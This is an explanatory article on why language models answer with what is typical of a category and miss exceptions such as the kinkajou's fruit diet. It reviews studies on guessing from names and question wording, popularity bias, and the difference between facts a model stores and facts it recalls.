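# When Language Models Give the Typical Answer and Miss the Exception

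## What does it mean to miss an exception, and when is the typical answer a mistake?

Language models are computer programs that learn to continue text, and most people use them as chatbots. One recurring error is to answer a question about a particular case with what is generally true of its category. For example, giant pandas belong to the order Carnivora, whose members generally eat meat. A model that relied only on that rule would say that pandas mostly eat meat, when they mostly eat bamboo. Few current models are likely to get pandas wrong, because people have written so much about them. The error is probably more likely with the kinkajou, a rainforest relative of the raccoon that also belongs to Carnivora but lives mostly on fruit, because far less text mentions it.

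An exception is a member of a category that lacks a feature most members have, and the default answer is the answer that is right for most members. *Know your exceptions* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2024) distinguishes exceptions from counter-examples and errors. If someone claims that pupils can reach a school only by bus or train, and Bob arrives by car, then Bob is a counter-example and the claim is false. If a student's record shows an ID number that another student also has, the record contains an error, and the rule that ID numbers are unique still holds. With an exception, both the rule and the report are correct. Pandas are an exception to "Carnivora eat meat", but the rule is still worth believing. The paper therefore defines an exception as "an individual justifiably excluded from a generalisation, without causing a contradiction". People must also expect the rule to cover the individual,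 so a dog is not an exception to "birds fly".

Exceptions are easy to confuse with atypical members of a category. Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge a member to be. It comes in degrees and concerns the member as a whole, while an exception concerns one feature. A penguin is an exception to the rule that birds fly, but not to the rule that they lay eggs. The standard typicality ratings come from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who in 1975 had 209 English speakers score items from 1 to 7. They rated robins and canaries among the most typical birds, and penguins and emus among the least. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, compared Rosch's ratings with the probabilities that models of the time, such as GPT-2 and BERT, gave to sentences like "A robin is a bird". The correlations ran from 0.24 to 0.41, so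 those small models had learned something about typicality from text alone, though not much.

Relying on categories is not a defect in itself. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) contrasts two facts about the Louvre. Little else follows from the fact that it opened on 10 August 1793, but knowing that it is a museum lets us infer a good deal that nobody has stated about the Louvre in particular. A learner that refused to make such inferences would be useless on anything new.

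### How a model comes to prefer the usual answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("preposterous" might become "prepo", "ster" and "ous"). It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of calculation, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary of at least tens of thousands is to come next. Chang and Bergen (2024) explain in *Language Model Behavior* that the program may then take the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities, and that it repeats the procedure until the text is complete. Training shows the model real text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Any facts the model learns in training are stored in these weights. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, as opposed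 to the information in the prompt, which is the text a user gives the model.

Nothing in this procedure marks a continuation as true. After "The giant panda mostly eats", "bamboo" gets a high probability because writers so often put it there. The training text contains fewer sentences about the kinkajou, and a great many about what carnivores eat. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can often reduce its training error on a rare fact by predicting a common, generic continuation instead of the true one. In their example, "peasant" is a safe guess for anyone born in eighteenth-century France.

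Language models' bias toward probable answers is clearest on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on decoding messages in a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. A mechanical rule produces the one right answer, yet GPT-4 got it 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When the experimenters slightly altered likely sentences, GPT-4 tended to restore the more ordinary wording. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in counting. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because writers use the number 30 more. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to work through a problem before answering, did better on the cipher,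 but its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least likely messages to 92% on the most likely, according to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). These models are old and their scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform, but the results show that the bias persisted in a model built for reasoning.

### When the default is a good bet

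Suppose a category has 1,000 members, and 950 of them have some feature. The feature's base rate is the share of members that have it, here 95%. A model that always gives the default answer, that the member has the feature, scores 95% overall and 0% on the 50 exceptions.

Whether it should do anything else depends on what it has learned about the particular member in front of it. The rule for combining the two kinds of information is Bayes' rule, which Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, write in terms of odds:

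O = Q × R

Q is the prior odds that a member is an exception, before any specific evidence. In this category, they are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. R is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the member is an exception than if it is ordinary. O is the resulting odds. R must be greater than 19 before "exception" becomes the more likely answer.

| Likelihood ratio in favour of an exception | Probability that the member is an exception |
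| --- | --- |
| 1 (no useful evidence) | 5% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 40 | 68% |
| 900 | 98% |

A ratio of 10 sounds like good evidence, and acting on it would still make the model worse. Say that some faint trace in the weights turns up for 80% of the exceptions and for 8% of the ordinary members. That is 40 exceptions and 76 ordinary members. A model that answered "exception" whenever it found the trace would get 914 of the 1,000 right, fewer than the 950 it gets by ignoring the trace altogether. If the trace turned up for only 2% of ordinary members, the ratio would be 40, the false alarms would fall to 19, and the model would get 971 right, including 40 of the 50 exceptions. So defaulting is sensible when specific knowledge is weak. (This assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. If missing an exception does ten times the harm of a false alarm, as it might with a drug allergy,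 the evidence needs to favour the exception by only 1.9 to 1.)

People appear to make a similar trade-off, since they tend to remember an object as more typical of its category than it was. Duffy (2006) describes Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea's account, in which shifting an inexact memory toward the category raises accuracy on average, though psychologists had long treated this shift as a distortion. The results of the experiments with children were consistent with this account.

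The typical answer can be a reasonable guess about an animal, but not once that animal is well documented as an exception. Suppose reference works correctly report 90% of exceptions and wrongly report one ordinary member in a thousand as an exception. A single entry reporting an exception then has a likelihood ratio of 900, which raises the probability of an exception from 5% to 98%. If that entry was in the training text or the prompt, giving the typical answer is an error of judgement as well as of fact.

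This arithmetic is harder to apply to real cases because the base rate depends on the category one starts from. Eating mostly bamboo is exceptional among Carnivora but normal for giant pandas. A model also learns how often people write things, which may differ from how often those things are true, since writers tend to mention unusual facts and omit ordinary ones. Its effective prior may therefore be well above or below 1 to 19.

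### The opposite error

The better-known failure in psychology is the reverse, called base-rate neglect, in which people tend to ignore how common something is once they have any description of the particular case. Kahneman and Tversky told one group of people that a set of personality sketches described 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group that it described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in the first group. The average estimates of the probability that a sketch described an engineer were 55% in the first group and 50% in the second. People used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch, but when they had a sketch that contained nothing relevant to either profession, both groups answered 50%.

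*The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) starts with a problem about a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab is in an accident, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says it was Green. The probability that it was Green is 41%, but people's median answer was 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy. Bar-Hillel argues that people ignore the base rate because it seems irrelevant to them. A model that misses an exception makes the opposite mistake, giving too much weight to the general figure and too little to the particular evidence.

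Humans and language models do not always err in opposite directions. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two hospital workers, a man and a woman, was the doctor and which the nurse, then added that one of them had performed surgery and asked again. Both models came close to the answer that Bayes' rule gives. But in nearly every trial they put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly zero, which makes the evidence conclusive and the base rate irrelevant, so the test reveals little about how they weigh evidence of moderate strength. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models ten questions about beliefs that people often answer incorrectly. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, and the later Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. But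 textbook problems like these state the relevant numbers, unlike a question about a kinkajou.

Models can also overreact. In the search tasks of *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models that reasoned before acting gave new data too much weight and largely abandoned their prior beliefs at the first step. *ContextAdapt* (2026) compares the two errors most directly, by testing models on professional rules with documented exceptions. In 3.5% of the relevant responses, models followed the default rule even though an exception applied, and in 1.3% they invoked an exception whose conditions had not been met. Both rates are low, but they suggest that missing an exception is the more common error, at least for rules of conduct, and that simply making models more willing to see exceptions would lead them to invoke more that don't apply.

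### Three ways to miss an exception, and one score

A model could answer that the kinkajou lives on meat for any of three different reasons.

The model may not have learned the exception, perhaps because its training text never mentioned the animal's diet or mentioned it too rarely. The typical answer is then the best the model can give unaided, though it could mark that answer as a guess.

The model may instead have the exception stored in its weights but fail to recall it for a particular question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest models they tested stored 95–98% of a set of Wikipedia facts yet failed to recall 25–33% of them when answering directly. In one *BrainBench* (2026) puzzle, someone must decide whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Walking is the usual advice for short distances, but the car has to be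 there to be washed. Models averaged 40% on questions of this type, and *BrainBench* attributes the failures to models not applying knowledge they had.

In the remaining case, the prompt states the exception but the model ignores it. The user has pasted in a zoo's feeding sheet that lists fruit, and the model still answers "meat". *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) asked models to judge arguments using only the premises supplied, and they did worse when the premises contradicted what they had learned in training, even though the logic was identical. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical study in which open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt included the relevant signs. That figure probably also includes diseases the models missed because they had never learned which signs go with them.

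The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More training text may help if the model never stored the fact, but it does little if the fact is already in the weights or the prompt.

The three failures can produce the same average accuracy. In the 1,000-member category, a model scores 95% if it never learned the 50 exceptions, if it stores all 50 but recalls none, or if it has all 50 in its prompt but disregards them. A model that gets 25 exceptions right but 25 ordinary members wrong also scores 95%. Confidence figures don't distinguish these cases either. A model that gave every member the default answer with 95% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right, but it would be wrong about every exception.

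An ordinary test also contains few exceptions. Two hundred questions drawn at random from this category would include about ten. A model that went from getting none of those right to getting five right would gain 2.5 points, which is within the usual margin of error for a test of that size. Badhe and colleagues describe the same problem in medical imaging, where it is called "hidden stratification": a system can have high overall accuracy and still consistently miss a rare, aggressive type of cancer. As a remedy, they describe dividing the test questions into groups, for instance by how often an entity appears in text, and reporting each group's score separately. Separate scores make the missed exceptions visible, but they don't show which of the three failures produced them. Finding that out takes more than one question about each fact.

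## How can we tell whether a model knows a fact or is guessing from the category?

A correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact, because a model that always gives the default answer is also correct most of the time. Researchers ran into this problem soon after they began testing language models for factual knowledge, and they developed several ways to distinguish recall from guessing to address it.

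### The LAMA test

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced a test called LAMA (Language Model Analysis). It turns facts into sentences with one word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". A model counts as knowing the fact if it ranks the right word, here "Florence", above about 21,000 others. The most accurate model was the larger version of BERT, which Google had trained to fill in missing words rather than to continue a text. On 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, it was right 32.3% of the time. A conventional system that extracted facts from sentences known to state them scored 33.8%, so BERT seemed to have stored a good deal of Wikipedia in its weights.

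LAMA also included a simple check on guessing. For each type of fact, called a relation, Petroni and colleagues scored a program that always gives the relation's most common answer. The program got 22.0% overall, a slightly inflated score because it picks each answer by looking at the test's own answers. BERT's lead over it depended heavily on the kind of relation. BERT scored 74.5% to the program's 1.8% on relations where each subject has its own answer, such as capital cities, but 24.3% to 22.0% on relations where subjects share answers and can have several each. For relations of the second kind, the scores gave little reason to think that BERT knew more than which answers are common.

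Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might be relying on which words tend to occur together. They also found that BERT did better when its training text mentioned the answer often, but not when it mentioned the subject often, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that guesses common answers.

### Guessing from a name

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) showed in *E-BERT* that some of BERT's correct answers came from guessing based on a person's name. When they asked for the native language of the French actor Jean Marais, BERT answered French. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, it answered Italian. It also answered Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and Albanian for Orane Demazis, both French-speaking actors. People with Italian-sounding names often speak Italian, so Ceccaldi is an exception, and BERT gave the default answer.

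LAMA-UHN, short for "unhelpful names", is the set of questions that remained after two filters removed those whose answers could be guessed from a name. It was built to measure how much such guesses contributed to BERT's score.

The string match filter removed every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as "Which company makes the Apple Watch?" It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

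The person name filter used BERT itself to find questions it could answer from a person's name. For Jean Marais, the researchers had BERT complete the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", then did the same with "Marais". If French, the correct answer, was among BERT's top three answers for either name, they deleted the question. They applied this filter to questions about languages, nationalities, birthplaces and places of death, replacing "language" with "city" or "country" where appropriate. It removed more than half of the questions about native languages.

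They also gave the questions to a version of BERT that received a vector in place of each name. The vector was a list of numbers that another program had calculated for that person or thing from Wikipedia's text and links.

| Questions | BERT (smaller version) | Same model, vectors instead of names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| After the string match filter | 22.3% | 29.2% |
| After both filters (LAMA-UHN) | 20.2% | 28.2% |

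Ordinary BERT and the version without names scored about the same on the original test. Without the giveaway questions, ordinary BERT's score fell by almost a third. If the remaining questions had simply been harder, the version without names should have scored lower too, but its score barely fell.

The string match filter accounts for most of the fall, but only because the person name filter applied to few relations. On native languages alone, BERT fell from 72.2% to 45.8%, while the version with vectors fell from 85.8% to 81.9%.

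LAMA-UHN doesn't show which of the deleted answers BERT knew. BERT may well have learned Jean Marais's language from text about him, but we can't tell by asking, because it woulday "French" whether it knew or guessed. Ceccaldi is a better test because the correct answer differs from the default guess. Exceptions are therefore useful even to researchers who aren't particularly interested in them.

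At least one later model made similar guesses. In an example from *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), the prompt stated that someone called Li Wei lived in Russia, but the small open model Mistral-7B based its answer on the cultural origin of the name. This is a single example, and the model is old.

### Guessing from the question

A model can also guess without using the subject at all. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that a relation's five most common answers cover, on average, 48% of its questions in LAMA. They built another test, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations, but made every answer within a relation appear equally often, so that the top five covered under 8% of the questions. A model that knew the facts would have spread its answers out to match. But BERT's five most frequent answers still made up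 52% of its answers on WIKI-UNI, compared with 58% on LAMA, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

Some of that fall may have another cause. Giving every answer equal space brings in more obscure ones, which BERT would have read less about. But when BERT didn't know, it evidently fell back on the same few answers. (It had to put something in the blank. Chatbots can decline to answer, but common ways of training and testing them reward guessing.)

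Cao and colleagues then removed the subject, leaving only "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the distribution of BERT's predictions for the prompt without a subject correlated above 0.6 with the distribution of its answers to the full prompts. They call this "guided guessing", meaning that the wording suggests a range of likely answers and the subject only moderately influences which one BERT chooses.

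Better guessing is easy to mistake for better recall. Researchers searched for wordings that would get more facts out of BERT. For questions about where people worked, they found that "was born in" scored 40%, compared with 11% for "used to work in". "Was born in" is a worse way to ask about work, but its usual completions happened to be closer to the test's most common answers.

Worked examples had a similar effect. When Cao and colleagues put ten solved questions before each new one, accuracy rose from 30% to 36%, mainly because BERT became better at giving the right type of answer, such as a country or a religion. Among candidates of the right type, the correct answer moved up the ranking in 33% of cases and down in 31%, so the examples barely helped BERT pick the right country.

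### Sorting individual answers

When a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have learned this fact about the author, or it may be guessing from her Swedish-sounding name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) combines several of the checks above into a procedure called PRISM, which looks for clear cases of each kind of answer.

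In one study, researchers put each question to the model in several wordings. They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and as a guess if it appeared for only one. A confident answer can still come from a shortcut, so they also checked whether the name or the wording would have suggested it, and used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model was likely to have memorised the fact. Finally, they asked about invented people. A model can't have read about someone who doesn't exist, so a confident answer about where such a person was born must come from a shortcut.

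Saynova and colleagues applied similar checks to 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, had completed correctly. Earlier researchers had taken the correct answers as evidence that the model knew these facts, and had used them to work out where models store facts. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of the answers probably relied on shortcuts, and that 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them, though the two groups may overlap. The earlier researchers were therefore partly studying something other than recall.

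The difference may also be visible inside a model. Saynova and colleagues corrupted the model's representation of the subject, then restored its internal state one point at a time to see which points brought the answer back. Restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had the largest effect when the model recalled a fact exactly, but no point stood out when it used a shortcut. A small classifier used these measurements to sort cases into exact recall, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text with no fact to complete. It was right 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

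That is encouraging, but all the shortcut cases involved invented people, while the exact-recall cases involved real and fairly well-known subjects, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. A missed exception can be harder to detect, since the model may guess from the name even when its training data included information about the person. The other models in the study, two versions of Llama 2, are also old.

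### What models answer when they are wrong

A model's wrong answers can also show how it guesses. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers to three sets of questions from Wikidata: who directed a film (10,964 questions), who performed a song (2,157) and in which city a basketball player was born (13,309). They tested six models from 2023 and 2024: ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 version from November 2023), Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Some did very badly. Qwen2.5 7B got 4% of the basketball questions right, with an average confidence of 79%.

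Outsiders can't count how often a name appeared in these models' training data, so Ni and colleagues used substitutes. They measured the popularity of an entity (a person, place or thing), or how widely people write about it, by counting the Wikipedia pages in different languages that Wikidata lists for it. For co-occurrence, or how often two entities appear in the same document, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer.

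ChatGPT named an entity more popular than the correct one in about 40–70% of its wrong answers, depending on the dataset, and one that co-occurs more often with the subject in about 20–40%. For the other models, the ranges were 44–79% and 5–47%, respectively. Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers tend to be popular or strongly associated entities.

The popularity figures are less impressive than they seem. If a model picked its wrong answers at random from the same pool as the true ones, the wrong answers would be more popular than the true ones about half the time. On films and songs, the figures for the five models other than ChatGPT are between 44% and 64%, which isn't far from that. The pull toward popular answers is strong only on basketball, at 69–79%.

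Co-occurrence is stronger evidence of knowledge for films and songs, because a director picked at random would rarely appear in many of the articles that mention the film. Ni and colleagues give the example of a model naming a film's producer instead of its director. The model has probably learned something about the film, and the stronger association with the producer may be suppressing a weaker one with the director that it has also stored.

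ChatGPT's median figures also differ sharply between the datasets:

| Dataset | ChatGPT's accuracy | Median popularity of the true answer, when ChatGPT was wrong | Median popularity of ChatGPT's wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movies | 94% | 21 | 5 |
| Songs | 72% | 31.5 | 39 |
| Basketball | 35% | 75 | 186 |

For questions about films, the typical wrong answer was much less popular than the correct one. This contradicts the simple explanation that a model names a famous director when it doesn't know the right one. Ni and colleagues suggest that the bias grows where a model knows least, which fits the accuracy column. But the questions also differ in whether they have a sensible default. A big city is a reasonable guess for an unfamiliar player's birthplace because many people come from big cities, but no director has made enough films to be a good guess for an unfamiliar film.

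Popularity was also related to how confident the models were in their wrong answers, though not on every dataset. Ni and colleagues calculated rank correlations for these answers, controlling each measure for the others. The correlation between confidence and co-occurrence was 0.18 to 0.50 on films and 0.14 to 0.66 on songs, but between −0.10 and 0.04 on basketball. The correlation between confidence and the answer's own popularity was 0.19 to 0.31 on films for every model except ChatGPT, where it was −0.11, and it was weaker on the other two datasets. The basketball correlations were probably weak because nearly all the answers there were popular cities that rarely co-occur with the player, so both measures varied little. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the link between confidence and co-occurrence was as strong in the larger models as in the smallest one.

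### Changing only the popularity

Ni and colleagues describe their findings as correlational. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. They kept each multiple-choice question and its right answer the same and changed only how famous the three wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 65.1% of 874 questions right when the wrong options were chosen at random, 58.7% when they were the most famous ones available, and 67.3% when they were less famous than the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%, in the same order. Compared with random options, famous ones lowered these two models' scores by about six or seven points. Both models are from 2025. Scores for several smaller open models barely changed. Llama 3 8B scored 44.9% with random options and 45.5% with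 famous ones, perhaps because a famous name that has little to do with the question is easy to rule out.

Abdallah and colleagues also had five open models answer without any options. On the questions they got right, the models then picked the correct option only 52% of the time when the wrong options were famous. The fame of the wrong options may not be the cause, since the paper doesn't give the models' scores on the same questions with less famous options. It reports that 99.8% of the wrong choices were more popular than the correct answer, but that figure means very little because every wrong option in that condition was more popular by design.

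### Correcting confidence with popularity

If popularity helps explain overconfidence, it might also help correct it. Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right, using the language model's confidence, the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the answer, and how often the two co-occur. They trained it on half the questions for each model and dataset and tested it on the rest. On average, confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

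Popularity contributed little to those two improvements. When the same network was given only the model's confidence, it still reduced the calibration error to 0.052. A standard statistical correction that also used confidence alone lowered confidence in wrong answers to 0.305. These models were overconfident nearly everywhere, so any method that learned this from examples could lower both numbers. Popularity did help the network separate right answers from wrong ones. With co-occurrence included, it classified 82.6% of answers correctly, up from 77.1%.

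That gain may come with worse results on exceptions. The network learns that an answer is more likely to be right if it often appears alongside the subject, so it would tend to underrate a true fact that few people have written down. A model that correctly said the kinkajou lives on fruit might therefore become less confident in that answer. Ni and colleagues didn't score exceptions separately, so their results don't show how often this happens.

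### Why one default and not another

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used questions with many right answers to test whether a model's default is simply the most frequent word that fits. Between July and October 2026, 105 models received 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", in most cases eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and carrot 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses. Even "Pick a word" produced "serendipity", an uncommon word, 46% of the time. The panel included recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and the major labs' models agreed with one another slightly more than the whole panel did.

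People also have favourite answers, but they favour them less strongly than the models do. Psychologists had already recorded people's first answers for 20 of the categories. On average, the most common answer made up 36% of people's first answers, compared with 69% for the models. The comparison is rough because the people were American students in about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could.

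The models' favourite answer was also the one with the highest word frequency in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it came up 4 times in 828 answers. If the models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourites would have averaged 12% of the total, but they averaged 63%. More common words did tend to come up more often within a category (the average rank correlation was 0.30), but frequency doesn't explain which word is the favourite or how large its share is.

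However, Parikh counted how often each word appears in text of any kind. People write about potatoes for many reasons, but may name carrots when they need an example of a vegetable. A model trained on their writing could still be following frequency, in the sense of how often a word is used as an example of its category, which Parikh didn't measure.

Later training seems to strengthen preferences that are already there. Parikh tested OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. The share of its answers that matched the panel's favourites rose from 23% after the initial training on text to 54% after fine-tuning (further training on example responses). Part of that increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. But even before fine-tuning, it ranked the favourite above the panel's other leading answers in 68% of categories,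 and fine-tuning didn't change that share.

Of 25 models that let users turn off thinking, the text that some models generate before they answer, 22 gave even more conventional answers with it on. That does no harm when the model is asked to name any tree. The result is weak evidence about whether thinking helps with questions of fact.

Asking for something unusual didn't produce much variety either. When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Models may have default answers for exceptions too. If so, telling a model to think of birds that can't fly would reliably bring up the penguin, but might seldom bring up the kakapo, a flightless parrot that far fewer people write about.

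## Are rarely mentioned facts missing from the model, or only hard to reach?

A model that lists the penguin as a flightless bird but leaves out the kakapo may never have learned that the kakapo can't fly, or may have stored the fact and failed to recall it. Tests from 2026 suggest that the largest models have stored many of the facts they get wrong about obscure subjects, at least when the subject has a Wikipedia article. Researchers had usually taken such errors as a sign that the model had never stored the fact.

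### The evidence for missing facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how many documents in a model's training text supported the answer to a question by counting those that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They used training sets that developers had published, 2.1 terabytes of text in all, and ran a program to identify the people, places and things in every document. The count is rough, because only some of these documents help answer the question. The researchers read one for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

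Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (weights), correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. Results on PopQA, a test that uses Wikipedia popularity instead of document counts, show a similar pattern.

Kandpal and colleagues found evidence that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. People who were given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the rarest facts. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had few.

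This looked hard to fix. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend held, BLOOM would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match human accuracy, nearly six million times as many as its largest version had. Gathering more text also seemed unlikely to help much, because mostly the same facts were rare in five separately collected training sets.

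These results show that a fact usually has to appear many times in the training data before a model reliably answers questions about it. A fact that appears only ten times may leave no usable trace in the model, or it may leave one that a plain question fails to retrieve. The model's answer is wrong in both cases, so these results can't distinguish between them. The retraining experiment can't either, because deleting every relevant document guarantees that the fact is missing.

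### Facts that nothing else predicts

Some errors must come from facts that the model never read. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calculates a minimum for these errors when the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else helps to predict them. Birthdays are the main example, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

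The minimum depends on the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. So many single mentions suggest that many other people are missing from the text altogether. The chance that the next birthday question concerns one of these missing people is about equal to the singleton rate, here 20%, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If the model answers such a question, it has to guess among 365 dates and will almost always be wrong. The errors in this argument therefore come from people the model never read about, and the singleton rate only estimates how often questions about them will come up.

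Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the singleton rate, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training statements. In the example, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a lower bound of about 18% before subtracting δ. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration by comparing the share of the training text with the share of the model's output that consists of answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability.

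This floor applies to base models, which have had the initial training on text but not the later training that turns them into chatbots. Initial training rewards a model for matching the probabilities in the text, which keeps δ small. Later training can train the model to output "I don't know", which avoids the errors but increases δ.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to teach models to admit when they don't know, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined worked this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero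 only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points.

Exceptions don't quite fit this theory, because their category does suggest an answer, but a wrong one. Suppose 20% of the questions concern animals that the model has never read about, and the default answer is right for 95% of those animals. A model that gave the default for all of them and answered the other questions correctly would get only about 1% of all the questions wrong, but it would miss every exception among the unfamiliar animals. The proposed scoring wouldn't discourage this, since a model that is 95% sure of the default should still answer when the confidence threshold is 90%.

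### Testing storage and recall separately

The floor doesn't show how many errors concern facts that the model did read and store. Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to find out. They sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, select facts that were hard to guess and unlikely to change. It also wrote questions about them and rejected any question with more than one good answer. After a final check by hand, 2,150 facts remained, with ten questions for each.

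One example is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The ten questions about a fact do three jobs:

- Two test encoding, or whether the model can complete the fact in the kind of text where it learned it. In one, the model continues the Wikipedia passage from just before the answer. In the other, it sees the same passage with a question in place of the last sentence. The passages are typically about 100 words long.
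- Four test recall without the passage. Two ask for the fact in its original order (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two ask for it in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?), each in two wordings.
- Four repeat the recall questions as multiple choice.

Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if it gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two encoding questions without thinking. They counted it as known only if the model passed all four recall questions. A fact that was encoded but not known was a recall failure.

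The tests covered 13 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 and four sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3. The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without thinking, and 11–12% even with it. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and they made up a larger share of errors in stronger models.

To see where popularity matters, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. Thinking added 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones, which narrowed the gap to 12.5. Multiplying these rates gives the approximate fate of 100 facts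 of each kind:

| What happened to the fact | Popular | Rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not encoded | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Encoded, but not recalled even with thinking | 4 | 16 |
| Recalled thanks to thinking | 11 | 19 |
| Recalled directly | 84 | 60 |

Most of Gemini-3-Pro's failures on rare facts were therefore failures of recall. Rarity still affected storage. A rare fact was about eleven times as likely as a popular one to be missing from the model, although this ratio is uncertain because only about two popular facts (0.5%) were missing. Among encoded facts, rare ones were 2.4 times as likely as popular ones to go unrecalled without thinking, and about four times as likely with thinking. Missing facts account for few of the failures because this model lacked so few of the facts.

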